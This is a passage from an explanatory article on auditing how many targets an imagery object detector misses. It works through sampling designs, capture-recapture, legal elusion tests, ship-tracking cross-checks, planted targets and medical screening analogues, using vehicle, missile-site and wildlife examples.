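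The auditor can allow for this by calculating the uncertainty from how much the counts vary between tiles. The standard error of the estimate, a measure of its typical error, is 67 vehicles if the 13 were in separate tiles and 149 if they were in these four. The clustered sample of 500 tiles is about as informative as 100 tiles with the vehicles spread out. With this clustering, recall could be anywhere from about 54 to 91 percent, and even this range is rough because only four tiles contained any vehicles.

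Misses can also cluster over much larger areas, since snow or haze affects a whole scene. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) accounts for this in a test on drone photographs from mountain searches. A second model, running on the ground, rescored the candidates that a small detector had proposed, which raised recall by 8.8 percentage points. One of the 15 locations held 1,312 of the 3,091 people in the test and contributed about half of the gain, so the researchers calculated a 95 percent range for the gain by resampling whole locations. They repeatedly drew 15 locations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain each time. The resulting range was 2.4 to 12.5 points.

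An auditor of satellite imagery can resample whole scenes in the same way. It also follows that the auditor will usually learn more from 500 tiles spread across 100 scenes than from 500 tiles taken from five scenes.

### When the sample contains no misses

Suppose people search the 500 unflagged tiles and find nothing. Scaling up gives an estimate of zero missed vehicles, but the auditor can't conclude that there are none. If a share *p* of the unflagged tiles contain a missed vehicle, the chance that *n* random tiles are all empty is

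(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a share *p* of the unflagged tiles contain a missed vehicle, the chance that a random sample of *n* tiles includes none of them falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 / *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Any larger share would produce at least one find more than 95 percent of the time. If analysts find no vehicles in a sample of 500 tiles, the limit is 3 / 500, or 0.6 percent, so about 56 of the 9,400 unflagged tiles could still contain a missed vehicle. With one vehicle in each of those tiles and 60 already found in flagged tiles, recall would be 52 percent, compared with 100 percent if none were missed. Recall could be lower than 52 percent if some of those tiles held more than one vehicle.

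Shi and colleagues applied this reasoning to the labels in their test of vision-language models. They checked all 60 places where at least three search methods agreed on a symbol that was not in the labels, and judged that none was a real symbol. They reported that up to 5 percent (3/60) of such places could still be labelling errors. That limit applies only to places where at least three methods agreed, so it doesn't cover symbols that every method overlooked.

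### Rare targets

Random sampling works reasonably well for vehicles because there are hundreds of them. It works badly for launchers. Suppose the detector flagged 10 launchers in the area and missed three, each in a different unflagged tile. Its recall for launchers is 77 percent. A sample of 500 of the 9,400 unflagged tiles has about a 15 percent chance of containing any of the three:

1 − (8,900 / 9,400)³ = 0.15

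In the other 85 percent of draws, people find no launcher and estimated recall is 100 percent. If the sample contains one launcher, that one scales up to 19 and the estimate is 35 percent. The method is correct on average over many samples, but no single sample can give an estimate close to 77 percent.

Searching a larger sample helps only if it covers most of the unflagged tiles. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the three launchers, people would need to search about 5,940 tiles, or 63 percent of the unflagged area. At the whale-search speed, this would take one person about 440 hours. Even then, the auditor would have good evidence that the detector misses some launchers, but only a poor estimate of how many.

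Anirudh and Turaga list random sampling among the methods that underestimate misses. Random sampling is strictly unbiased, but when misses are rare, most small samples contain none, so a person who draws just one will usually get an estimate that is too low.

Medical researchers have shown how much a few cases can change the result. In the invented screening study by Cronin and Vickers, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors do a biopsy on 75 of these and confirm disease in 50. They also do a biopsy on 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. The recall of the scan, corrected for the patients nobody checked, depends on how many of those 40 are ill:

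| Missed cases found among the 40 | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A single patient can change the corrected recall by 10 points or more. Cronin and Vickers describe a 2004 study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer. Of the 435 women in the study, 122 had the definitive examination. The study found no missed cases and so reported a corrected recall of 100 percent, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70 percent. In contrast, a study of a heart scan found 32 missed cases and reported 65 percent. With 25 missed cases it would have reported 68 percent, and with 40, 62 percent.

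An auditor should base the sample size on how many misses people are likely to find, and a few dozen is a sensible aim. If 2.6 percent of unflagged tiles contain a missed vehicle, people need to search about 1,150 tiles to find 30 such tiles.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated 5,000 patients, a tenth of them ill. In the simulation, about 10 percent of the patients were checked, with preference given to those with high test scores. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. The true value was 75 percent, but five repeats of the checking gave corrected estimates from 55 to 85 percent. Over 2,000 repeats, the 95 percent confidence intervals included the true value only 77 percent of the time.

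They then changed which patients the computer checked. When it checked 60 percent of patients but almost none with low scores, the ranges included the true value only 67 percent of the time. When it checked 10 percent, spread more evenly over the scores, the ranges included the true value 93 percent of the time. An imagery office therefore can't make up for checking few unflagged tiles by checking thousands more flagged ones.

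### Searching the doubtful tiles more heavily

The simplest way to get more information from the same number of tiles is to use the candidates that the detector discarded. Tiles with a candidate just below the threshold are more likely to contain a missed vehicle than tiles with no candidate, so the auditor samples a larger share of the first group and corrects for the oversampling afterwards.

Suppose 900 of the 9,400 unflagged tiles have a candidate just below the threshold. The auditor draws 165 of these at random and 335 of the remaining 8,500. People search all 500 tiles in full:

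| Unflagged tiles | Number | Searched | Vehicles found | Vehicles each find represents | Missed vehicles, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a candidate just below the threshold | 900 | 165 | 33 | 5.5 | 180 |
| All others | 8,500 | 335 | 3 | 25.4 | 76 |

The total is 256 missed vehicles, so recall is 69 percent. If each vehicle is in its own tile, the standard error is about 50, compared with 67 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need nearly 900 tiles to reach the same standard error.

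Anyone who omitted the correction would pool the results, scale the 36 vehicles in 500 tiles up to 677 in 9,400 tiles, and wrongly report a recall of 49 percent.

The 900 doubtful tiles produced 33 of the 36 finds, but searching only those tiles would miss the vehicles for which the network proposed no candidate. The three finds in the other tiles account for most of the remaining uncertainty, so the auditor searches twice as many of those tiles as doubtful ones.

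The design loses its advantage where the scores are poor, as they were for the Air Force's missile detector when the viewing angle changed. If vehicles were equally common in both groups of tiles, this split would give a standard error of about 75, slightly worse than simple random sampling. The estimate would still be correct on average, because the correction depends on how many tiles the auditor drew from each group, not on the quality of the scores. The auditor needs access to the discarded candidates, which many systems may not save.

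### DISCount

Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCOUNT*, take this idea further with a method for counting objects in large image collections. Instead of dividing the tiles into two groups, they let the detector's count for each tile set that tile's chance of selection. This is called importance sampling. The method has four steps:

1. The detector counts the objects in every tile. Write *g* for its count in one tile and *G* for its total over all tiles.
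2. A computer draws *n* tiles at random, with a chance proportional to *g*. A tile with ten detections is ten times as likely to come up as a tile with one.
3. People establish the true count, *f*, in each tile drawn.
4. The estimated total is the detector's total multiplied by the average ratio of true count to detector count:

estimated total = *G* × average of (*f* / *g*)

If the detector counts 900 vehicles and the true count in the sampled tiles is on average 1.1 times the detector's count, the estimated total is 990. Dividing the number of real vehicles the detector found by this total gives its recall.

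Perez and colleagues tested DISCount by counting damaged buildings in 113 satellite images of the area hit by the 2018 tsunami at Palu, Indonesia, and roosting birds in weather-radar records from around the Great Lakes. The detectors alone had average errors of 136 percent for buildings and 149 percent for birds. DISCount needed about a third as many samples as uniform random sampling to reduce the error to 20 percent.

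They also report that it requires 9 to 12 times less labour, but an auditor of missed objects shouldn't count on that figure. The figure is based on people only verifying the detector's boxes, at 9 seconds each, while the comparison method has them draw and verify boxes from scratch, at 34.5 seconds each. Checking only the detector's boxes would leave missed objects out of the true count in step 3. The bird test has a related weakness, because its "true" counts are the detector's own output after people screened and corrected it, so they may lack roosts the detector never marked. The building test used separate labels, so the threefold saving in samples is more credible there.

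A tile with a detector count of zero has no chance of selection, so a simple version of the method would never search unflagged tiles. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to each count. How much to add matters a great deal. Suppose the auditor gives each of the 9,400 unflagged tiles in the invented case a count of 0.01. These add 94 to the detector's 900, for a total of 994. Of 500 draws, only about 47 will be unflagged tiles, and a single vehicle in one of them will raise the estimated total by

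994 × (1 / 0.01) / 500 = 199 vehicles

About three times in ten, the draws will include no missed vehicle from an unflagged tile, and the estimate will leave out all 244. With a count of 0.1 instead, about 255 of the 500 draws are unflagged tiles, and each missed vehicle found there adds 37 to the estimate. This makes the estimate more stable, but each find still adds about twice the 19 it would add in a simple random sample.

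The uncertainty is also easy to understate. In the bird test, ranges meant to include the true count 95 percent of the time did so at most about 80 percent of the time. A few tiles with very large ratios contribute much of the variation, so a sample that misses them makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

DISCount is therefore better suited to estimating how many vehicles are in an area than to auditing a detector that misses every vehicle in some tiles. An auditor could combine the two approaches by searching all flagged tiles and using the scores of discarded candidates to set each unflagged tile's chance of being sampled. Perez and colleagues' extension for several regions would help report recall by terrain. It draws one sample from the whole collection and uses the tiles that fall in each region. For the tsunami area, this gave lower errors than separate samples of the same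 total size.

### Pooled testing

Anirudh and Turaga borrowed a different method from disease control. When an infection is rare, a laboratory can mix blood from several people and test the mixture once. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. In Anirudh and Turaga's version, missed pedestrians take the place of infections, and a person's glance takes the place of the blood test.

Their software uses the size of the detector's boxes to divide the undetected parts of each photograph into patches that should contain at most one pedestrian. It picks two patches at random, averages them into a single ghostly picture and asks the user whether a pedestrian is visible. It continues until the user has said yes twice. If this takes *T* pictures, the estimated share of patches with a pedestrian is

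*p* = 1 − (1 − *n* / *T*)^(1/*s*)

where *n* is the number of positive pictures, here 2, and *s* is the number of patches in each, also 2. If the second positive is the fiftieth picture, *p* is about 2 percent. In a set of 10,000 patches, the detector would have missed about 200 pedestrians.

The method is quick because it stops at two positives, but two positives are very little evidence. In the example of 50 pictures, a 95 percent range would run from about 25 to about 560 missed pedestrians. Anirudh and Turaga found that the estimates were close to the true numbers on a simple set of photographs. On a second set, filmed from a moving camera in a crowded street, the method underestimated the misses. People there appeared at many different sizes, so the software could not divide the pictures into suitable patches.

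The researchers simulated the answers from the datasets' labels rather than testing people, so the results can't show whether people recognise a pedestrian in a patch about 50 pixels wide with another patch blended over it. A camouflaged launcher would be even harder to recognise. Pooling saves work in a laboratory because testing mixed blood takes about as much effort as testing a single sample. Blending pictures, however, makes the object harder to see, and the researchers found no studies of whether people search blended pictures faster than separate ones. Until somebody tests this, an auditor is better off reviewing whole tiles.

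### How lawyers test what they discard

Lawyers have the same problem with documents. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that fit the other side's requests, and a collection may contain millions. Software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and people review only those near the top. To check for missed documents, lawyers review a random sample of the rest. They call this an elusion test, and it estimates elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

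Without such a test, people are poor judges of how much they have found. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1985 study in which experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75 percent of the relevant documents, but had actually found 20 percent.

Low elusion is easily mistaken for high recall. In the tile case, elusion is 13 / 500, or 2.6 percent, but recall is 70 percent, not 97 percent, because 2.6 percent of a very large number of unflagged tiles accounts for a lot of vehicles.

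The same confusion affects sample sizes. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number among lawyers. Grossman and Cormack point out that the margin for recall is several times larger. In the tile case, a sample of 500 gives a margin of about 1.5 points either way on the 2.6 percent, but about 10 points on recall. Grossman and Cormack think samples of a few hundred or even 2,400 can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

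An elusion test also can't reveal relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. In 2018 a federal court in Illinois adopted a fuller procedure for an antitrust case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), with Grossman as the court's special master. It requires three random samples:

- 500 documents that reviewers accepted as relevant
- 500 documents that reviewers rejected
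- 2,000 documents that nobody reviewed

An expert on the case then judges all 3,000 in one batch, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it before. The parties scale each sample up to the size of its group and calculate recall from the three totals. Under the order, a recall of 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove one, because the importance of the missed documents also matters. Importance matters in imagery too, because a count of thirteen missed objects doesn't show whether they were delivery vans or launchers.

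The three samples can give a very different answer from the elusion test alone. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written by an executive at an e-discovery firm, illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
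| Relevant, estimated | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last column and counts the reviewers' decisions as correct, which gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76 percent. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37 percent. The example is extreme because the reviewers wrongly rejected more relevant documents than they accepted, but real reviews have also produced large gaps.

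O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two tests on 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over the failure of an insurance company, with ten experienced barristers as reviewers. They found that the elusion test gave "inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates". ACEDS lists five of their comparisons, in which the elusion test estimated recall at 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the fuller method did, including one case of 94 percent against 65 percent. Two of the study's authors, Grossman and Cormack, had an interest in the outcome because they had developed a competitor to the tool that the elusion test was used to check. But simple arithmetic explains the gap, and a later study found the same effect.

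That study, published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a generative AI tool found 88 percent of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people working with older ranking software found 64 percent. ACEDS adds that the older software had reported 100 percent recall for the team's review. The software's elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the calculation gave 100 percent, as in the last row of Cronin and Vickers' table. The 64 percent came from an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection, including documents the team had read and wrongly rejected.

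Elusion tests remain popular despite this. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* explains that they are easier to interpret and that sampling a whole collection becomes burdensome when relevant documents are rare. Some courts now require more than an elusion test. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a case about insulin prices in which Express Scripts wanted to exclude documents that had been through quality control from its validation sample. The judge was concerned that this would make the recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable", and ordered the company to sample the full collection, as in the Illinois case. An imagery office would create the same problem if its sample left out tiles that a supervisor had already checked.

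An auditor can draw the same three kinds of sample, from accepted boxes, rejected boxes and unflagged tiles, and also search the flagged tiles for vehicles without a box. When analysts reject boxes that are on real vehicles, their reports contain fewer of the vehicles than the detector found. Suppose that 40 of the 200 boxes rejected in the tile case were on real vehicles, in addition to the 700 accepted. The area then contains 1,044 vehicles. The detector found 740 of them, a recall of 71 percent, while the analysts' reports contain only 700, or 67 percent.

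## Second readers, known sites and planted targets

A random sample of unflagged tiles gives an accurate recall only if the people who search it find every object, and people miss some. *Detection of Endangered Deer Species Using UAV Imagery* (Roca, Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone survey of marsh deer in Argentina that produced 39,798 photographs. Four scientists and 168 trained volunteers searched the photographs, zooming in and scanning from left to right and top to bottom, and at least two people checked each one independently. They found 231 deer. A detector later flagged deer that they had missed, and the count rose to 285. If the whole increase came from new animals, the people had found at most 81 percent.

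Individual readers also differ a lot. In *Unmanned Aerial Survey of Elephants*, four people read the same drone images and missed 1, 5, 11 and 3 of the 34 elephants. The reader who missed 11 had finished fastest. The total of 34 comes from comparing the four readers' results, so it leaves out any elephant that all four missed.

An auditor can use a second search to estimate how many objects the first one missed. Other checks use objects whose positions the auditor already knows, from an outside source or because somebody planted them. The auditor can also wait for missed objects to turn up later.

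### Estimating what two searches both missed

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. Maxim, Harrington and Kennedy (1981), in *A Capture-Recapture Approach for Estimation of Detection Probabilities in Aerial Surveys*, explain the method with an example. Biologists tag 1,000 fish and put them back in a lake. They later catch 800 fish, of which 80 have tags. About a tenth of the fish in the lake therefore have tags, so the lake holds about 10,000 fish.

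In imagery, the first search does the tagging. Suppose it finds 700 vehicles, a second search of the same tiles finds 600, and 420 vehicles are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the first search's recall among the 600 vehicles on the second list should match its recall among all *N* vehicles:

420 / 600 = 700 / *N*

*N* = 700 × 600 / 420 = 1,000

The first search therefore has a recall of 70 percent and the second 60 percent. Together they found 880 different vehicles, which leaves an estimated 120 that both missed. The 95 percent range for the total is about 970 to 1,030.

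An auditor can apply this method to the people who search the sample. In the earlier audit, the first search found 13 vehicles in 500 unflagged tiles. Suppose a second person searches the same tiles and finds 12 vehicles, including 10 of those 13. The estimate for the sample is then 13 × 12 / 10, or 15.6 vehicles. Scaling up from 15.6 instead of 13 lowers the detector's estimated recall from 70 to 66 percent.

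The method requires both lists to contain only real objects and the auditor to recognise when two boxes mark the same one. If the auditor failed to match 40 of the 420 vehicles on both lists because the boxes were slightly out of place, the estimated total would rise to 1,105. If instead the auditor matched all 420 but the second list included 60 rocks as well as its vehicles, the estimate would be 1,100.

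Medical researchers have used the method to estimate missed disease. *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening* (Goldberg and Wittes, 1978) develops it for programmes that don't follow up everyone who tests negative. It requires at least two independent ways of detecting the disease. The paper applies it to a breast cancer programme with four roughly annual examinations, and long-term follow-up of the women supported its usefulness. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) treats the case in which doctors know the true status only of people who tested positive. An office that reviews only the boxes from two detectors is in the same position. By assuming that the detectors are independent, it can estimate how many objects both missed, which its review log doesn't record.

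### When both searches miss the same vehicles

Suppose 125 of the 1,000 vehicles are under camouflage nets that neither search can see through, and the searches are independent for the other 875. They still find 700 and 600 vehicles, but now have about 480 in common:

700 × 600 / 480 = 875

The first search's recall appears to be 480 / 600, or 80 percent, when it is 70 percent. The estimated total is right for the vehicles the searches could have found, but it leaves out the 125 under nets. Its 95 percent range of about 855 to 895 also makes it look more precise than the correct estimate did.

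The same bias arises when some vehicles are easier to see than others. Maxim and colleagues give an example of 100 objects, of which 40 are so obvious that everyone finds them and the other 60 each have a 50 percent chance of being found. Two interpreters would each find about 70, with about 55 in common. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 89 objects and a recall of 79 percent, although each interpreter found only 70 percent.

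The two detectors compared earlier probably share misses in this way. They found 700 and 840 vehicles, with 630 in common, so together they found 910, and the estimated total is 933. If there are really 1,000 vehicles, both detectors missed 90 of them, not the estimated 23. A person is usually a better second searcher than another neural network because they are less likely to make the same mistakes, though a camouflage net or a shadow can hide a vehicle from both.

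The estimated total can also be too high. This happens if the second searcher can see the detector's boxes and concentrates on the ground between them, which makes the overlap too small. The second searcher should therefore work from images without the boxes.

Part of the bias disappears if the auditor separates easy ground from difficult ground. Suppose 500 vehicles are in the open and 500 are in woods, and each search finds 90 percent of those in the open and 30 percent of those in the woods:

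| | Found by each search | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 450 | 405 | 500 |
| Woods | 150 | 45 | 500 |
| Everything pooled | 600 | 450 | 800 |

Adding the two separate estimates gives the correct total of 1,000 vehicles, while pooling the data gives an estimate that is 200 too low. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses the weaker assumption that two searches are independent among objects with the same recorded characteristics. The auditor can record terrain, vehicle size and image quality, but usually can't record whether a vehicle that nobody has found is under a net.

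### Adding a third search

A third search lets the auditor test whether the searches are independent. Maxim and colleagues give an illustrative case in which three interpreters find 60, 89 and 109 objects. The first and second have 48 in common, the first and third 52, and the second and third 81, and all three found 47. Estimating the total number of objects from each pair in turn gives 111, 126 and 120. But the three interpreters found 124 different objects between them, so the estimates of 111 and 120 must be too low.

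If all three searches were independent, the estimated total would be 126, and the three interpreters should have had 37 objects in common. They actually had 47. Maxim and colleagues then assumed that 35 objects were so obvious that nobody could miss them. This fitted the counts much better and gave an estimated total of 131.

Statisticians often make a different assumption for three lists. They allow any two interpreters to agree more often than chance would predict, but assume that this tendency is equally strong among the objects the third interpreter found and those the third missed. For three searches, the number that everyone missed is then

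(found by all three × the three counts found by one search only) / (the three counts found by exactly two searches)

(47 × 7 × 7 × 23) / (1 × 5 × 34) = 312

The total would be 436 objects instead of 131. The estimate of 312 is very unstable because only one object was found by the first two interpreters and missed by the third. With two such objects, it would have been about 156. Even with far more data, the auditor would have to justify the assumption. If agreement were twice as strong among the objects the third interpreter missed, the estimate would double to 623, and the model would fit the observed counts equally well.

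Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that this is a general problem. Models that differ only in what they assume about the objects on no list can fit the data identically and give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that researchers who can't justify such an assumption should give no estimate. Using more lists allows for more complicated dependence, but *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the assumption becomes harder to interpret with more than three. An auditor who can't justify the assumption can still report an upper limit on recall, using the number of distinct objects found across all searches as the total.

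### Tests on animals

In *Polar Bears from Space*, Stapleton, LaRue and colleagues (2014) tried the method on satellite images of Rowley Island in northern Canada, which covers about 1,100 square kilometres. Two people searched the images and found 92 bears between them. The capture-recapture estimate of the total was 94, with a range of 92 to 105. The observer who found 96 percent had studied polar bears in the field. The other, who found 42 percent, had long experience with satellite images but none with bears.

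A helicopter survey a few days earlier had estimated 102 bears. The agreement is encouraging, but the helicopter estimate ranged from 69 to 152, so it is also compatible with dozens of missed bears. Both totals exclude cubs, which the observers couldn't reliably see in the images. They noticed five likely family groups, while the helicopter survey suggested about 28. If the method had included cubs, both observers would have missed many of the same animals.

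The two observers spent 100 hours on their independent searches and found the work so tedious that it was hard to recruit anyone else. The 500 tiles in the earlier audit cover about the same area, so a double search of them could take roughly as long.

Wild horse herds allowed a stricter test because researchers had catalogued every animal in several of them. Lubow and Ransom (2016), in *Practical Bias Correction in Aerial Surveys of Large Mammals*, had observers in the front and back seats of an aircraft look for horses independently. Their model accounted for group size, vegetation, snow, distance and other conditions. In six surveys, its estimates ranged from 8.5 percent too low to 13.7 percent too high, even though observers missed up to an estimated half of the horses.

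Another pair of surveys went less well. Officials removed 467 horses between two helicopter flights, but the estimated population fell by 509, with a range of 497 to 527. The error was only 9 percent, but the true number was well outside the range. Lubow and Ransom think the helicopter disturbed the horses in a way their model could not correct. Conditions that affect both observers can make an estimate wrong even when its range is narrow.

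Bennitt, Costelloe and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge*, used second readers to count a detector's misses directly. Their software followed buffalo in drone video and put a coloured dot on each animal it detected. Three people watched 95 short clips and counted the buffalo that crossed a line without a dot. They agreed on 61 clips, and one of the three went through the other 34 again, noting each missed animal. A fourth person checked eight of those 34 clips.

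The software had counted 2,972 buffalo, and the reviewers found about 700 more, so the software had detected about 81 percent of the final count of 3,676. The fourth person found no animal that the main reviewer had missed, but with so few clips, the main reviewer's recall could have been as low as 91 percent. Everyone could also have missed buffalo hidden behind other buffalo. The task was still well designed for an audit, because people looked for unmarked animals instead of judging the marks.

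### Missile sites in south-eastern China

An auditor can avoid some of the problems of a second search by using places where another source has already established what is there. The best public example for a military target is a University of Missouri study, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017). The researchers chose about 94,000 square kilometres of coastal China where an open-source list recorded 14 missile sites. They trained a detector on 94 other Chinese sites, all outside the search area.

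Three students with some experience of satellite imagery searched the whole area by eye. All three found two sites that were not on the list, which raised the reference total to 16. Six other people, four novices and two with long experience of imagery, worked through about 2,100 candidates from the detector, ranked by score. A web page showed each candidate in a close-up beside a wider view, and the reviewer pressed a key to accept or reject it.

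| | Sites found by each person, of 16 | Time per person |
|---|---|---|
| Search by eye | 15, 12, 14 | 42 to 77 hours |
| Novices reviewing candidates | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 35 to 50 minutes |
| Experienced reviewers | 15, 15 | 27 to 59 minutes |

Average recall was 85 percent for the search by eye and 86 percent for the novices. The novices' 81-fold saving in human labour does not account for about 13 hours of computer processing.

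All six reviewers missed the same site, which all three people searching by eye had found. The detector had given it a confidence of 99.999 percent, but the software then discarded any detection with no others next to it, so the reviewers never saw the site. The researchers could trace this loss only because they had a list of sites to compare with the results.

The list also allows a rough capture-recapture check on the total of 16. The best of the three students found 15 sites, including 13 of the 14 on the list, which gives an estimate of 14 × 15 / 13, or about 16.2. This supports the total unless the same well-hidden sites were missing from both the list and the student's finds.

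Sixteen sites are too few to measure recall precisely. If a method finds 15 of 16, its long-run recall could be anywhere from about 70 to almost 100 percent. In the follow-up study, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, a newer detector found all 16 with only 354 candidates, but its long-run recall could still be about 83 percent.

Known sites may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since somebody has already found them. The sites in this study were fixed installations, typically with a ring of launch pads around a central position. Marcum and colleagues also left 361 valid sites out of their worldwide dataset because the launch pads didn't fit inside the detector's viewing window. Recall for such sites is weak evidence of how well the detector would find a single mobile launcher under trees. A list of known sites is easy to reuse but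 takes a long time to check properly, and the three searches by eye took 180 hours in total. Reviewing the detector's candidates would also have revealed the two new sites, since five of the six reviewers accepted both, but it could not have revealed a site that the detector had missed.

### Ships that report their own positions

International rules require most large ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. An auditor can collect the broadcasts from the time of a satellite image, work out where each ship should appear, and check whether the detector drew a box there. This reveals ships the detector missed without anyone having to search the unflagged water.

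A ship travelling at 15 knots moves about 460 metres in a minute, so the auditor has to use the broadcasts before and after the image to estimate where the ship was when the image was taken. In a crowded harbour, a box on one ship can easily match another ship's signal, which makes recall look too high. Broadcasts can also be false, so the auditor should check the image for a ship at the reported position before counting a miss.

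The main weakness of checking a detector against ship-tracking data is that the ships an intelligence agency most wants to find may not broadcast. Warships can switch their transmitters off, smugglers have reason to do so, and many small boats carry none. Suppose 200 of the 300 vessels in an area broadcast. The detector finds 180 of those 200, but only 50 of the 100 silent ones, most of which are small. Its recall is 90 percent against the tracking data but 77 percent for all vessels.

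Capture-recapture on the two lists doesn't solve this, because large ships are more likely both to broadcast and to be detected. The detector found 230 vessels, so the estimated total is 200 × 230 / 180, or 256 instead of 300. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) draws on the same statistical tradition to compare detections of rooftop solar panels with official registers that are also incomplete. An auditor of ship detection should likewise treat the tracking data as a second imperfect list, report recall by vessel size, and use other means to test detection of vessels that don't broadcast.

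### Inserting targets into images

When real targets are too rare to provide a useful test, the auditor can plant some. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which X-ray software occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software shows that the object was artificial. If the screener clears the bag, the software records a miss and notifies the screener. Supervisors know how many threats the software has inserted, so they can calculate the share that each screener found.

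Planting pictures of weapons from a library measures how well airport screeners find those pictures under normal working conditions. The airport can't use the result to work out how many real weapons get through, because nobody knows how many passengers carry one or how closely those weapons resemble the pictures.

To test a detector, an auditor has to insert the objects before the detector runs. Putting them directly into the review queue tests only the analysts. Suppose an auditor adds 200 launchers to satellite scenes, the detector flags 140, and analysts accept 133 of those. The detector's recall is 70 percent, with a range of about 64 to 76 percent, and the combined recall of the detector and analysts is 66.5 percent. The earlier random sample of 500 tiles had only about a 15 percent chance of including any of the three missed launchers. The test also counts launchers that a later filter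 removes, as happened with the Chinese site that the reviewers never saw.

Inserted objects can be easier to detect than real ones. They may have sharp edges, or shadows that point the wrong way. A neural network may respond to differences in image noise that people can't see. Testers also tend to use clear pictures of clean vehicles and place them in the open. If the library of pictures is small, analysts may learn to recognise them.

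Planted targets can also be harder to find than real ones. A real launcher may have tracks leading to it and support vehicles nearby, and both detectors and people may rely on such clues. A launcher that software has placed at random in a ploughed field lacks them. An object inserted at slightly the wrong scale or viewing angle may not resemble anything the detector has learned. Xu and colleagues' aircraft detectors, trained on synthetic images, found nearly all of one type of real aircraft but fewer than a third of another, so the difference between artificial and real objects probably varies by type.

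The auditor should therefore calibrate the test with real objects. If a detector finds 70 percent of real trucks in a labelled set and 90 percent of trucks inserted into similar scenes, the inserted ones are too easy to find. The auditor cannot make this comparison for a new launcher that nobody has real images of, although planted targets would be most useful in that case.

Planted targets also carry the risk that someone will act on them as if they were real. Airports can manage this risk more easily because a screener learns within seconds that a planted gun was artificial. In a military system, a detection may go to several other systems and appear on a commander's map. The tester therefore has to run the exercise on a separate copy of the system, or mark each planted object so that software removes it before anyone can act on it. The mark must stay hidden from the detector and the analysts.

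### Vehicles on a test range

Physical targets avoid the problems of pasted pictures. The armed forces can park vehicles or decoys at recorded positions on a range and have a satellite or drone photograph them, so the light, shadows, haze and sensor noise are real. The search for volunteers on the Croatian mountain and the landmine trials with harmless stand-ins were tests of this kind. Army vehicles that log their positions during an ordinary exercise could serve the same purpose without anyone having to arrange them.

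Planting targets is also the only method described here that can give a complete count of what was on the ground. The testers know about a launcher in a barn or a truck under a net even though nobody can see them in the image, so they can report recall for all the vehicles and for the visible ones separately. Repeated searches of the same image cannot give recall for all the vehicles.

The disadvantages are cost and limited realism. Somebody has to supply the vehicles, move them, hide them convincingly and keep them in place until a satellite passes in clear weather. As with sampled tiles, vehicles spread over many scenes are more informative than the same number in one. If the developers trained the detector on images of the same range, the test will overstate its performance. Results from an American desert range also can't show how a detector will perform in a snowy forest.

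An inflatable decoy launcher may look real in a photograph but not in a thermal or radar image. When a test uses decoys in place of real launchers, a detector's box on a decoy counts as a success, but in a war the same box on an enemy decoy would be a false alarm. A detector that learned to reject decoys could therefore score worse in the test even though it had become more useful. Testing with real vehicles avoids this problem, but an army seldom has many of its opponent's vehicles.

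### Cancers found between screenings

Medical screening programmes have a further source of evidence, because missed cancers are usually found later. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last round. A programme can calculate its recall by dividing the number of cancers it detected by the total number of detected and interval cancers.

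Gommers, Hernström and colleagues used this measure in a randomised trial in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

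| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

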